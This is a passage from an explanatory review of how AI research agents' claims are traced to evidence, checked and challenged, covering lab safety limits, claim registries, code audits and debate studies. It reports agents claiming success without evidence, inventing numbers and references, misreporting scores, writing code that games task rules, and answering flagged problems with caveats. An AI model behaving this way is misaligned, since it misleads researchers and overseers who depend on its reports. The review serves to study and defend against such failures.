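The main objection to preset limits is that they cover only what someone thought of. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) lists complete sensor failures and unknown chemical reactions among the events that require a safe shutdown, because they can fall outside any formal model. The checks in Liu and colleagues' system do not assess chemical hazards, so they would let through a dangerous experiment that used an approved well and method.

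An experiment can also stay within every safety limit and be worthless. On the SIMS instrument, keeping the first film's setting would have put the other three films outside the required range without endangering anything. In Möller and colleagues' campaign, the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero and passed its automatic analysis. The operator asked the agent to investigate, and the raw spectrum supported the result, showing no detectable product. A supervising program would have halted the campaign after five such results in a row. Experiments finished roughly once an hour, so a broken detector could have wasted about five hours and the materials for five reactions before the halt.

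Limits can change an agent's behaviour as well as restrain it. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored data with different injection budgets. Under tight budgets, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. In the only run with enough budget for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st.

Live approval lets a person judge the particular case, but the agent has to wait for the decision. *PUDA* (2026), a system for connecting agents to laboratory hardware, can require approval before commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or consume samples. Du and colleagues also recommend human confirmation for consequential or irreversible actions, in addition to the fixed limits.

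Taken literally, that rule would have required a person to approve all 35 SIMS measurements, since each destroyed part of a film. Ievlev and colleagues avoided this by reserving spare locations in advance, so the researcher had already agreed to lose some material. Live approval is more useful when nobody has agreed to the loss beforehand, or when software cannot detect the relevant fact. Möller and colleagues require a technician at the machine to certify the vial layout before any chemistry starts, because a correct command sent to the wrong vial would pass every numerical check.

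A laboratory can also leave out live approval by accident. Du and colleagues describe BAIT MCP, a program that passes agents' commands to X-ray instruments. It deliberately has no step for human approval, because its developers want approval to happen in the software that runs the agent, where the operator can see it. If that software has no approval step either, the agent can move the hardware without anyone reviewing the command.

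## How is a claim traced back to its evidence, and what does the trace prove?

A veto helps only if someone can tell that the work is wrong, and traceable claims are meant to make that possible. With a recorded link from a claim to its evidence, the reader does not have to search through thousands of lines of logs. But the link may lead to the wrong place, or to a real result that does not support the claim.

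The simplest design points to a source and leaves the checking to the reader. Stricter designs compare each number with the experiment's records, report a task as done only once its files exist, or attach evidence to each claim before the agent writes the paper.

### A link to a source

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and reads the literature for up to 12 hours. Every statement in its reports cites either a publication or a notebook containing the code and its output. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, so without these citations a reader would be very unlikely to find the source of any one sentence.

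Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports, using their own analysis or literature search. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall. They confirmed 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two to interpret a result. About a fifth of the statements were not confirmed, although every one had a link to its evidence.

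The scientists did not see the linked code or papers. The test measured whether the statements were correct, but not whether the links supported them or would have helped a reader find the errors.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates research reports from 14 language models by checking whether each link opens, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the stated fact. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on the third measure, factual accuracy. Accuracy also fell as the models searched more, while the other two measures stayed stable. A working link to a relevant page is therefore little evidence that the page supports the claim.

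*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial systems invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, so those links lead nowhere.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) blame the way agents search. An agent typically converts texts into lists of numbers and retrieves those whose numbers resemble the query's. A trial in which a drug worked and a trial in which it failed use similar words, so both match the sentence "the drug works". The search measures whether a paper is on the topic, not whether it supports the sentence.

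### A registry of every measured number

AutoResearchClaw checks the numbers in its papers against its own experiments. According to Liu and colleagues, the system keeps a registry of every value its experiments produce, along with the mean and standard deviation for each condition. It fills the paper's results tables directly from this registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. After the agent writes a draft, a checker extracts every number from the text and looks for a match in the registry.

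If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match in the registry, the program rejects the whole document. In other sections, it replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder. The checker also tests whether each number is reported for the right condition. If method A scored 0.81 and method B scored 0.86, the sentence "method A reached 0.86" would fail, even though 0.86 is in the registry.

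The program checks references separately, looking up each one by identifier or approximate title in up to four scholarly databases. A language model then labels each reference verified, suspicious or hallucinated, and the program deletes those labeled hallucinated.

The system can also stop without writing a paper. In a test of different levels of human guidance, 13 of 70 runs produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage, where the program will not continue without a usable measurement. The causes included missing software, datasets that would not load, and designs too large for the computing budget. Stopping contained these failures by keeping empty studies from becoming papers, but someone still had to find out what had gone wrong.

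Liu and colleagues tested the verification checks by removing them. They ran the system without human input on ten machine-learning topics, three times per topic, and kept the best-scoring paper for each. A paper passed if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Three of the ten papers passed with verification, compared with five without it. However, a manual audit found that three of these five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

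A difference of two papers on ten topics could easily be chance, and the average score was slightly lower without verification (5.48 versus 5.62). The three papers with unmeasured values are the more useful finding, because they show that a quality score can miss invented numbers. The team that built the system also ran the test and the audit.

A number that matches a logged value can still be attached to the wrong result. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines this problem and describes a checker that tests whether the words around a number identify the correct result. Because a large log may contain a matching value by coincidence, the checker also compares each number with nearby decoys.

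When this checker was run on 99 papers and reports from research agents, human annotators judged most of the claims it left unverified to be traceable. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a number is false. For example, an author may have subtracted one logged result from another, and the difference would not appear in the log. AutoResearchClaw's rule of rejecting a document over one unmatched number protects against invented numbers but risks rejecting correct work.

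### Real numbers that answered nothing

One of the ten topics, T10, shows what a registry cannot catch. The study compared ways of splitting data for cross-validation to find which works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on one part of a dataset and testing it on the rest.

In the fully automatic run on this topic, mentioned earlier, AutoResearchClaw recorded an estimation bias of exactly zero, with no variance, for all eight strategies. Bias here means the gap between estimated and true performance. Eight different strategies should not all be perfect on a small sample, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the experiment.

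Every zero in the resulting paper was a real, logged measurement. The registry held 51 of the run's metrics, the claims passed the numeric check, and a reader could have traced any number to its correct source. Yet the paper gave no basis for choosing a strategy. The trace did not show that the paper was weak, but the system's final quality check gave it 4 out of 10, below the pass mark.

A second run on the same topic received scripted interventions, including an instruction to check that the strategies gave different results. This run compared nine procedures, found differences between them, and scored 8. One pair of runs with guidance written in advance cannot show how often a live researcher would think to request the same check. But the useful instruction concerned the experiment's design, and comparing the text with the log would not have produced it.

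### Checks before and after a run

A registry compares a draft with whatever the experiments produced, whereas *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) makes the agent state in advance what evidence will count as success. This statement, which the paper calls a contract, names a run, the files it must create, the measurements it must log with their permitted ranges, and the required status, "finished".

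Before any code runs, a gate rejects contracts that have missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three agents must also approve the contract. After the run, a second gate queries MLflow, a program for logging machine-learning experiments. It checks that the run exists and has finished, that every promised file is there, and, if the contract requires it, that the measurements fall within range. If a check fails, the task goes back for repair, with at most two retries per phase. The system reports the task as successful only if it passes both gates.

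Chen compared three versions on eight small tasks, such as training an image model on part of a dataset. A claim counted as false if the agent reported success but the evidence was missing.

| Version | Reported false-claim rate | Tasks with verified evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model only | 100% (8 of 8) | 0 |
| Check after the run only | 25% (2 of 8) | 5 or 6; two tables disagree |
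| Checks before and after | 0% | 7, with one task blocked in advance |

These rates are less conclusive than they look. In the instructions-only version, logging to MLflow was optional, so an agent could do a task properly and still have its claim counted as false. The 100% rate shows that none of the eight tasks left the required evidence, but it doesn't prove that all eight claims were lies.

The 25% has a different problem, which is that neither of the two claims concerned was false by Chen's own definition. That definition requires the task to be marked as a success. According to Chen's case studies, one run logged five of eight promised measurements, and the other had a placeholder where its run number should have been. In both cases, the check after the run returned "failed" and blocked the claim. The later check alone therefore seems to have stopped every false claim. The earlier check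 saved computing time by catching the two bad contracts before any run.

Chen ran each version once, with a single model from 2024, and argues that one run is enough because a file either exists or does not. But an agent may log its results on one attempt and fail to do so on the next. No person took part in any of the runs.

The gates are also permissive. Chen's sample contract allows the model's loss (a measure of its error) to be anything from 0 to 5, so a run with a badly trained model would pass, as would an all-zero result like T10's.

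### Evidence attached before the prose

Google's Chain-of-Evidence extends the idea from whole tasks to single sentences. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, set out what each kind of claim needs:

- a citation must lead to a real publication whose content fits the description
- a number must lead to a recorded output, such as a line in a log
- a description of a method must lead to the code that carries it out
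- a conclusion must follow from other supported claims.

ScientistOne is a research agent designed to make its claims traceable to evidence. Before drafting the paper, it writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag naming a log line, a score file, a reference or an ablation result. A fixed program confirms that each tagged item exists and that the main score is the one the experiment produced. A language model then looks for contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons, and the system drops or softens the claims that failed. If too few claims have support after two rounds, the run ends without a paper.

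The agent writes the text only after this. Paraphrasing can change a claim, so a second checker compares each statement in the draft with its tagged evidence. It compares numbers with the log, uses a language model to check whether the abstract of a cited paper supports the sentence, and tests descriptions of methods by looking for overlapping text in the log. The system rewrites or removes any statement that fails.

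It also strips every tag from the finished paper, so readers need the run's files as well to follow the links.

Across 15 papers, the checker matched 627 of 639 numbers to the log lines cited for them. Most of the 12 failures were checker errors, such as reading the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result, but Meng and colleagues found two to four real mismatches. However, the checker treats two numbers as equal if they differ by up to 5%, so a logged accuracy of 90% could appear in the paper as 94% and pass. In machine learning, four points can be the entire improvement a paper reports.

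Vague praise is harder to check than a number. Meng and colleagues found that an automated reviewer rejected some of ScientistOne's papers for phrases such as "near-optimal", which the checker had let through.

### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues also audited papers from ScientistOne and four other agents. Each agent wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computer-systems problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data across cloud networks. All five agents used the same language model. The researchers reran the submitted code to see whether it reproduced the reported score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and had language models compare each paper's method section with its code.

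| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that did not exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
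| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives the rate of phantom references in the other systems as "up to 21%", which is DeepScientist's rate. Across all four of those systems, 66 of 778 references (8.5%) were phantom, and the AI Scientist had none. The rates differ because ScientistOne and the AI Scientist take their references from database searches, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher have the model produce them from memory. AutoResearchClaw's three phantom references were the same faulty entry repeated in three papers, because a file supplied with the system gave a real 2013 paper the wrong title.

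Some of the scores that failed the audit came from real calculations but were reported as something else. In one AI Scientist paper, the submitted code scored 22.79, but the text reported 25.39, which came from an ablation of a different version. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system had calculated an internal quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. It gave a baseline on the same invented scale, so the paper was internally consistent. Other failures are weaker evidence of dishonesty. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed in the audit because helper files were missing, and some failures were due to random variation between runs.

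A reproducible score also doesn't show that a paper describes its method correctly. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3% of the rerun, but it described an algorithm that the code did not contain. In that system, the agent that writes the paper does not see the logic of the final program. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a separate audit tool that checks for this kind of mismatch by comparing a paper's claims with its code, both by reading the files and by running them.

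ScientistOne once made the same mistake when its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Google's announcement uses that phrase as an example of what the competing systems got wrong.

Google built both the winning system and the audit, and the audit's design favours a system made to pass it. The other four agents also had to work on tasks they weren't designed for. The AI Scientist needed the most rewriting, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between method and code. People reviewed every failure the audit flagged on scores, rules and references, so those failures are real, but nobody measured how many the audit missed.

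The check for rule-breaking missed at least one case in Google's own work. Papers from three systems, including Google's ScientistOne, contained code that rearranged a table's columns in a way that raised the score without solving the problem as intended. A paper counted as breaking the rules only if at least three of five language-model judges flagged it. AI-Researcher's paper met that threshold, but only one judge flagged ScientistOne's. That paper's score reproduced perfectly, and its trace led to a genuine log entry.

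The audit also checks only that references exist. Whether the cited paper supports the sentence remains, according to Meng and colleagues, an open problem.

### Claims as separate records

In all these systems, a claim is a sentence inside a document. If the agent rewrites the sentence, the result of an earlier check may no longer apply. It is also hard to list every claim that failed. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each claim as a separate record. The record holds the claim's text, references to its evidence and, where possible, the exact value the agent read and the comparison it made. A program or person then checks the claim and attaches a verdict such as supported, unsupported, contradicted or needs human review.

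Suppose a draft says a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The system creates a record for the claim and links it to the relevant row of the experiment log. A numerical checker reads the row, finds a smaller gain, and attaches the verdict "unsupported" to the record, along with both numbers. A reviewer can then search for unsupported claims and find this one without reading hundreds of model calls.

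New entries in the log never overwrite old ones. If a later experiment contradicts a claim, the log keeps the original claim and its first verdict alongside the new verdict, so anyone who disputes the claim's status can argue about specific entries. The log also stores where a sentence came from separately from what supports it. For instance, a sentence may come from an earlier draft even though the data contradict it.

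Yin and colleagues work at the Advanced Photon Source, where a claim may depend on a physical sample and on an instrument file that arrives hours later. Their paper offers a proposal with worked examples but reports no test of whether reviewers find more errors with its proposed method. They write that a claim record "is not a guarantee of truth", because the verdict is only as reliable as the checker.

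### Measuring a trace

Once claims and links are separate records, it becomes possible to count them. Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures under the name Auditable Autonomous Research:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of links in which the source supports the claim. A checker scores each link from 0 to 1, and the link counts if it exceeds a threshold chosen for the field.
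- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its path and its sources.

An invented paper with 40 claims shows why the first two can differ. Every claim has at least one link and some have several, for a total of 50. Sources here include publications, log lines and code files.

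| Kind of claim | Claims | Links | Links that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Statements about earlier work | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Descriptions of the method | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Conclusions | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 30 |

Coverage is 40/40 (100%), so the paper is fully linked, but soundness is 30/50 (60%). The conclusions, which most readers will remember, have the worst support, with two good links out of eight.

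Soundness can also mislead because it weights every link equally. If the agent added 50 routine numbers, each correctly linked to its log line, soundness would rise to 80/100, but the 20 bad links and the weak conclusions would remain. Readers would learn more from separate results for each kind of claim than from a single average.

The other two measures are harder to obtain. If the sources disagree on five points and the paper mentions one, contradiction transparency is 20%, but someone has to find all five first. Measuring audit effort requires timing experts as they check claims. At six minutes per claim, checking all 40 would take four hours. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in each path as a quick substitute, although a short path can lead to a very difficult paper. They give a small worked example of the measures but no results from real agents.

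*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing platform for research agents that uses a stricter version of coverage, called trace completeness. This is the share of claims that a chain of recorded steps connects to earlier claims or cited work, where each step follows a named rule of inference that software can verify. If 8 of the 40 claims had such a chain, the score would be 0.2, even though all 40 have links.

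Trace completeness then feeds into an overall confidence score:

confidence score = 0.4 × average confidence in the claims + 0.35 × reproducibility + 0.25 × trace completeness

A new paper that nobody has tried to replicate gets 0.5 for reproducibility. With an average confidence of 0.8 and a trace completeness of 0.2, the paper scores 0.32 + 0.175 + 0.05 = 0.545. If the agent filled in formally valid but empty steps for the remaining claims, the score would rise to 0.745 without any new evidence.

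Dogah recognises this risk and calls it trace inflation. The proposed remedies include using agents to search for empty steps and lowering the reputation of anyone who vouched for the paper. Traxia is still partly a design, and Dogah reports no empirical results, so nobody yet knows whether the remedies would work.

### Has anyone used the traces?

In some of these tests, people used the records, mainly as auditors. Liu and colleagues compared papers with measurement logs by hand, and Google's reviewers confirmed the failures that their software had flagged. Neither test checked whether a trace helps an ordinary reader.

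*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for answering questions about scientific papers. The tool splits both an AI-written answer and the source papers into separate claims and pieces of evidence, then shows which claims in the answer have support, which have none, and what the answer left out. The comparison version had ordinary source links that opened the relevant passage.

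The study analysed results from 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who each used both versions to edit AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. With PaperTrail, their average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but their editing barely changed. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the average was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. They clicked on the evidence more often with PaperTrail (12.5 times, compared with 8.3), but the numbers varied so much between people that this could also be chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

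More detailed evidence therefore made these readers warier of the model but did not make them rewrite more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in limited time left participants little attention for editing. Their measure counts only how many words changed, so a participant who corrected one false number would score almost the same as one who changed nothing.

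## How can a claim be challenged, and what happens to it then?

The NASA readers who tried PaperTrail could see which claims lacked support, but they could only respond by rewriting the text. A rebuttal path would have let them file an objection that somebody had to answer.

### What a rebuttal path needs

Designers first have to decide who may object to a claim. For a research agent, that could be the scientist running it, other agents, or any outside reader. Allowing more objectors catches more errors but also lets in more bad objections, so the system needs a rule for what an objection must contain. At a minimum, an objection should name the exact claim, the step that is wrong, and the reason or evidence for thinking so, because the agent can't answer a vague complaint such as "this seems weak."

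Someone has to be responsible for answering each objection, usually by a deadline. If unanswered objections lapse, the agent can defeat them by ignoring them, but if they stand, anyone can hold up a study by filing objections faster than the agent can answer them.

What counts as an answer to a challenge is harder to define. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents' own automated reviews had already raised many of the same problems, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the same team published by AI as Normal Technology. But the agents responded by adding caveats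 to their findings and continuing in the same direction. One of the human reviewers called the prose "dense and heavily hedged".

This evidence comes from only two runs, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. Still, it suggests that a caveat should count as an answer to a challenge only if it narrows what the paper concludes. Otherwise, the agent should have to produce new evidence, show that the objection is mistaken, or withdraw the claim.

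Something other than the agent that made the claim, such as a person, another model or a fixed rule, has to decide whether the answer to a challenge is good enough. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a majority vote or a model acting as judge can produce a decision without showing why the opposing claims were rejected. They also object to debates with a fixed number of rounds, because reaching the limit doesn't mean the matter is settled. A disagreement about a fact may need another experiment, however many rounds have passed.

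Finally, the record has to change. The claim gets a new status, and the old status, the objection and the answer all stay visible.

### Attacking a premise, a conclusion or an inference

Suppose a paper reports that a new method scored 0.74 on a test and an older one scored 0.71, and concludes that the new method is better. A reader could challenge a premise by showing that the 0.71 came from an outdated version of the older method. They could challenge the conclusion with a replication in which the older method scored higher. Or they could accept both numbers and challenge the inference, for example by showing that the new method was trained on some of the test questions.

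*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) calls these three moves undermining, rebutting and undercutting. Each needs a different answer. A corrected score for the older method would not fix the leaked test questions. A conflicting replication does not show what was wrong with the original, so whoever made the claim would have to find out why the two results differ. A flawed inference is the easiest problem to miss when checking a trace, because both numbers would match the log.

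### How Lara assigns a status

He and Liu's Lara is a computer language for writing research arguments as programs that can be checked automatically. The author declares each claim, the evidence, the argument that connects the two, and any known objections. A policy, fixed in advance, attaches critical questions to each type of argument. In one example, an argument from a controlled experiment has to address whether the units were assigned at random, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the effect holds on other data. If an argument leaves a mandatory question open, the checker rejects the program.

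Objections must meet the same standard. Each must be a complete argument and name the premise, conclusion or inference it attacks. A failed experiment in the records does not count against a claim until somebody files it as an attack.

The checker then works out which arguments survive, using a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. It accepts every argument that has no attackers and marks as defeated every argument that an accepted one attacks. Next, it accepts any argument whose attackers are all defeated, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either one, both stay undecided.

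Each claim ends up with one of four statuses:

- justified, if the checker accepts at least one complete argument for it
- contested, if it accepts none but at least one is undecided
- defeated, if complete arguments exist but all of them have fallen
- gap, if the claim has no complete argument at all.

Most reviews don't clearly distinguish a claim that has a gap from one that has been defeated, though the author needs to supply something missing in the first case and answer an objection in the second.

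### One exchange in three rounds

He and Liu demonstrate this with a paper on pruning, which shrinks a language model by removing parts of it. They follow three of its claims. The first compares the pruned model with the original on a benchmark. The second is that a term in the pruning formula, based on the statistic kurtosis, is critical to the result. The third is that the method needs little memory during training.

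At submission, the benchmark and memory claims have complete arguments and nobody has attacked them, so both are justified. The kurtosis claim starts as a gap because it rests on an experiment that was run only once, which leaves the mandatory question about variation between runs unanswered.

The reviewers then file three attacks. In the first, they dispute the premise that the benchmark protocol was fixed. In the second, they present a replication that reached the opposite conclusion. In the third, they accept the memory measurement but deny that it establishes the claimed footprint.

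Nobody has attacked the protocol objection or the memory objection, so the checker accepts both and rejects the benchmark and memory arguments. The replication and the benchmark argument attack each other, which alone would have left the benchmark claim contested. But the protocol objection has already defeated the benchmark argument, so the checker accepts the replication too.

In their reply, the authors attack the evidence behind the protocol objection and the inference behind the replication. This defeats both objections, so the benchmark argument is accepted again. Under Lara's rules, the authors had to answer both. If they had answered only the protocol objection, the replication and the benchmark argument would still have conflicted, and the claim would have ended as contested.

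The authors also fill the gap in the kurtosis claim by supplying the missing figures on variation and an argument that uses them. The figures alone would not have been enough. The authors file nothing about memory, so that claim stays defeated. Lara has no command for conceding a point, because leaving an attack unanswered has the same effect.

| Claim | Submission | After the reviews | After the reply |
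|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparison | Justified | Defeated | Justified (restored) |
| Kurtosis term is critical | Gap | Gap | Justified (newly supported) |
| Low memory use in training | Justified | Defeated | Defeated (conceded) |

He and Liu wrote the reviews and the reply themselves, starting from the gap in a real paper's record. The example shows that the rules give sensible results for one exchange, but not that working scientists could or would write their objections this way.

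### What Lara leaves to people

The calculation is very reliable, but there are weak points in its inputs. He and Liu proved most of the calculation's properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and their working checker agreed with the Lean version on all 739 core test inputs.

Someone has to translate each sentence of the paper into a formal statement, and the checker cannot verify that the translation is faithful. It also takes the admitted evidence as given, so a well-formed false objection will defeat a true claim if nobody answers the objection.

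Small choices in the translation can change the outcome. In another of He and Liu's examples, two findings disagree about whether one pruning method beats another. If both carry the same label for the experimental setting, they attack each other and both end up contested. If the labels differ, the checker detects no conflict and both can be justified. That is correct when the settings really differ, but an author could also hide a real disagreement by labelling the settings too finely.

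Another way to save a claim would be to exclude the evidence against it. A policy that sets aside a doubtful measurement also removes any objection that relied on it. When excluded evidence might have affected a claim, He and Liu's checker reports the claim as "evidence-blocked" instead of treating it as justified.

People also have to write their objections down. He and Liu had a model encode 60 claims from 27 research records, including some that agents had produced. Of these claims, 48 were classified as gaps, nine as justified and three as defeated. The sample contained only three valid attacks. He and Liu cannot say whether the original researchers left objections out or the encoding missed them, and nobody has yet reviewed the model's annotations. The 48 gaps are therefore weak evidence about the research itself.

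### Agents that criticise other agents

AutoResearchClaw generates objections automatically, using two debate panels of three agents each. Before the experiments, an Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist judges whether they are feasible, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. Another agent merges their views into two to four testable hypotheses. After the experiments, an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist debate the results, and the merged assessment separates supported claims from unsupported ones before writing begins.

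Liu and colleagues removed both panels in the same ten-topic test they used for the verification checks. The average quality score fell from 5.62 to 4.25, and the number of papers that passed fell from three to one. No other single component made as much difference to quality. Because both panels were removed together, the test cannot show whether they improved quality through better hypotheses or through more careful reading of the results.

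The panels only partly allow for rebuttal. The Skeptic can object, but Liu and colleagues describe no rule requiring a separate answer to each objection, and the agent that merges the views could leave one out. The automatic run on cross-validation included debate and still produced a paper with eight identical zeros.

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) challenges reviewers' objections, on the grounds that reviewers are often wrong. Its system creates reviewer agents for each paper, each with its own criterion, such as statistical rigour. For every weakness they report, they must give a description, a category and a location in the paper. An author agent then reads the whole paper and contests each reported weakness for up to three rounds. The system drops any objection whose final combined score for validity and evidence is below 0.4.

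For a paper on language models for antibodies, 12 reviewer agents raised 36 objections, and 14 survived. One reviewer agent said the paper left out alternative training objectives. The author agent pointed to the paper's explicit justification for its choice, and the objection was dropped with a score of 0.32. Across all the test papers, about 40% of objections survived.

Zou and colleagues compared the surviving objections with human reviewers' criticisms that senior conference reviewers had judged valid. They used F1, a score out of 100 that is higher when a system finds more of those criticisms and adds fewer others. DIAGPaper scored 50.23 with the author agent and 45.19 without it, the largest drop from removing any part of the system.

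The author agent judges whether an objection is "valid" by checking it against what the paper says, and it does not look at code or data. If a paper misdescribes its own experiment, the agent could use the false description to dismiss a correct objection. Many of the objections that wrongly survived were plausible but unreasonable, such as demands for much larger experiments. A rebuttal path probably needs to let authors answer that a request is outside the scope of the study.

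### Reading a paper and rerunning it

The largest trial of criticism among agents ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. Times Higher Education reports that 936 agents each led one study in laboratories run by people, who chose the broad themes. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a paper with more than 40 co-authors, described the results that November.

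The agents routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public. One posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" as soon as it found the mistake, before the study had ended. It is unclear how many of these corrections followed another agent's objection.

The co-authors nevertheless concluded that discussion among agents did not ensure rigour. Agents that judged a manuscript by its text alone often overlooked errors in the experimental code. In the last week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers also ran the code and checked the data, and caught flaws that text-only review had missed.

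Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), citing the science site Hayadan, reports that when important review comments were tested against the code and data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either way, testing changed the outcome about half the time, so a review process that accepts a well-written reply without such a test would often reach the wrong conclusion.

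The same problem may affect the study's most favorable result. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints. For how well claims matched the evidence presented, they gave the agents 9.32 out of 10 and the humans 7.23. If the judges read only the text, they could have missed the same coding errors.

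Some developers now make rerunning the study part of review. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer model, from a different family than the agent's model, reruns the study from its records before the agent revises the paper. A different model is less likely to miss the same errors, though the two may share much of their training data. All five of Fujimura's runs ended in a revised paper with results that others can recompute. Five runs are too few to show how many errors this kind of review catches.

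### Does a debate help a human judge?

If a person has to decide who is right, it matters whether hearing both sides improves their judgement. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones.

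Each person first judged a claim true or false. In 448 sessions, they then watched two AI debaters argue opposite sides for three rounds and could question either one. In another 448, they spoke to a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side. The debaters and the adviser had relevant sources to cite. Afterwards, the person judged the claim again.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was therefore about 10 percentage points higher with debate. The gap was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which could easily be chance.

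The comparison depends heavily on the adviser being wrong about half the time. Combining the study's figures by which side the adviser took gives a clearer picture:

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser arguing the true side | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| One adviser arguing the false side | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

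People did better after hearing only the truth than after hearing a debate, and far worse after hearing only the falsehood. Debate therefore protects against a misleading adviser, but on these numbers it would beat a single adviser only if that adviser was right less than about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because people might respond differently to an adviser they knew to be more reliable. Still, it suggests that debating every claim could make judgements worse if the research agent is usually right, and that debate is more useful for claims already in doubt.

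Debate also made people with mainstream views less likely to switch from a correct judgement to a wrong one. This happened in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

The study had no group that only read the sources, so it cannot show whether the argument itself helped or only the extra information did. The claims were also short and had known answers. Judging whether an agent's code has leaked test data into training takes different skills, and both debaters could miss the leak.

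### Making agents try to refute themselves

All these methods rely on somebody noticing a reason to object. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that an agent should have to look for those reasons itself. Under their proposal, a claim based on existing data would come with a record of serious attempts to refute it. The agent would suggest other explanations and run the checks most likely to reveal them, such as testing whether a third factor explains the result.

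Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own findings, but doing so took time they could spend writing the next paper. An AI agent that can produce an analysis quickly can also quickly try to refute it, so, the argument goes, there is less excuse for leaving this out.

To show how easily agents can find support for a claim, Fa and Culjak gave two of them data from the same US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second found essentially no effect.

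The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its estimate per 1 nmol/L. Converted to the first agent's unit, its interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. That range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule it out. The example still shows that an agent can reach the headline it was told to find, but a good reviewer should also have objected to the headline "no correlation".

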